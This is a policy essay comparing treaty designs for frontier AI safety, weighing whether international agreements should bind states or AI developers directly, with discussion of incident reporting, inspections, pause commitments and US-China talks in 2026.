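Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, move somewhat closer to an agency treaty. After reviewing proposals made since 2023, they recommend compulsory audits of developers' models, security and management, overseen by a network of AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development. These institutes are mostly national bodies, so much would depend on whether one country's institute could stop a company in another. One of the proposals they review, by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), would have an international organisation certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, giving states outside the system a commercial reason to join.

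In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas criticize most proposals for international AI institutions for borrowing loosely from existing institutions and neglecting treaty design. This may partly explain why the draft treaties place duties on states almost by default. None of the reasons the drafters give for this choice shows that a duty placed directly on developers would be unlawful or unworkable.

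### What direct duties could add

Supporters of direct duties can argue that there are few companies to bind. The draft UN treaty on business and human rights would cover businesses of every size, while an agency for frontier AI might supervise fewer than twenty. However, national regulators can supervise a handful of companies just as easily, and most of these companies are in two countries. National supervision would still do nothing for the rest of the world unless those regulators shared what they learned.

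A better argument is that the developers hold most of the relevant knowledge. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, contrasts them with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states and long experience of inspecting chemical plants. The OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon. Outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to publish, including reports on their own conduct under a G7 framework described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

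Opponents can answer that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects private plants even though its treaty binds only states, which impose the necessary duties on companies through national law. The developers' knowledge is therefore a strong reason to make reporting compulsory and to allow international inspection, but a treaty requiring states to legislate could do both.

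Home states' interest in leniency is a harder problem. A government may depend on a developer for tax revenue, military software and a lead over its rivals, and it may prefer not to tell those rivals that the developer has lost control of a model. Governments can quickly relax rules that they think handicap their own companies, as the United States did when it paused enforcement of its foreign bribery law. Under a legislation treaty, a home state that ignored the missed deadline in the example would probably face only criticism from other members.

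A direct duty would survive such a change of policy, but it would have little effect if the same government controlled the only prosecutors and courts able to enforce it. The argument therefore favours the agency treaty much more than the court treaty. Opponents will add that a lenient government would never join an agency treaty. Supporters can reply that governments change, and that a cautious one could bind its successors for at least the treaty's notice period. The annotated draft requires twelve months' notice and makes a departing state give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. Finke recommends four months, because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build.

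Supporters also want a treaty to set one standard for all developers. State deadlines for reporting safety incidents differ, with New York set to allow 72 hours and California allowing 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But laws can converge without a treaty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical safety frameworks. New York's law also lets the office that administers it accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule.

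Uniformity matters more for duties that weaken a developer's position in the market. Sofi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures, explaining that such promises do not work when competitors make none. Reporting an incident is far less of a burden than pausing, so a developer can do it even if its rivals do not. A common rule on pausing would need to bind all developers at once, although a legislation treaty could also achieve that if every home state carried it out.

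### Consent, speed and the missing court

The most serious objection to direct duties is that the leading developers are mainly in the United States and China. If both governments agree to a rule, each can impose it on its own companies by legislation. If either refuses, an international agency will be unable to enter the data centres in that country, whatever the treaty requires of companies. Scher and colleagues call the two countries essential to any agreement, and estimate that an American pause without China might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

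Supporters can answer that a state may consent to a rule and still not carry it out. The United States and China might both sign, and then each suspect the other of hiding incidents. If developers reported straight to an agency, governments would find it harder to delay or edit the reports. That is a real advantage, but a treaty that binds only states could achieve much of it by requiring them to pass laws that make developers send the agency a copy of their reports.

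A treaty might also take too long to negotiate. Talks on the UN business treaty began in 2014 and are still going, while AI models change within months. Governments can move faster after a disaster. They adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it took effect the following month. Its short text helped, as did leaving each state to arrange reporting for its own reactors. An agency treaty would also have to settle inspections, fines and appeals, and would almost certainly take longer.

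A treaty could allow its technical parts to be changed without a new negotiation. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, which sets broad obligations and leaves details to later protocols, but they want firm duties from the start wherever states already agree. The annotated draft lets the head of its agency change computing thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change can stand for up to thirty days without the executive council's approval. Some such power seems necessary, because the thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

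Opponents are right that no existing international court could hear a case about a missed report. The African court that the Malabo Protocol would empower to try companies does not exist yet, and the protocol covers different wrongs. The lack of a court matters less for a reporting duty than for a criminal charge. An agency could impose a modest fine and let the company appeal to a small panel or to arbitrators, whose authority the company would accept as a condition of its licence. Persuading states to let the agency fine companies would be much harder than creating the panel.

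National licensing may also bind developers sooner than any treaty. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. No treaty body has ever acted against an AI developer. But a government can lift such an order as easily as it imposes one, and other countries have no say in either decision. Licensing by the home state protects foreigners only when that state's interests match theirs. Australia, for example, would need a separate rule to ensure that it is told about the next break-in.

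### The politics in late 2026

Governments have recently moved towards national rules and voluntary promises from companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which is law.

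In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting President Xi in November, but gave no details. An incident channel fits a legislation treaty well, because each government would need a law requiring its developers to supply the information. Nothing in these talks suggests that either country would let an international agency fine its companies.

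A legislation treaty with international inspections and compulsory warnings between governments therefore looks like the most realistic of the three, though it would only partly solve the problem of the lenient home state. Direct duties may work best as a fallback, requiring a developer to report to an agency whenever its own government had not enacted the required law or had failed to pass on the warning. The court treaty seems the weakest, because it needs nearly as much national legislation as a legislation treaty and has no independent enforcer.

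The case for an agency treaty would be stronger if clear evidence emerged that a government with a good reporting law had hidden a serious incident to protect its own developer. It would also be stronger if the EU's AI Office regularly received prompt reports from American and Chinese developers and fined one that failed to report. An agreement between the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors would strengthen the case even more, since it would show that the two governments could accept outsiders in their data centres.

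Other evidence would count against binding developers directly. If cheaper training allowed hundreds of companies to build dangerous models, an agency could no longer supervise them all closely, and states' control over chips and territory would matter more. If frontier developers began moving to countries without reporting laws and kept their foreign customers, neither direct nor indirect duties would achieve much until the remaining states were willing to close their markets to them.
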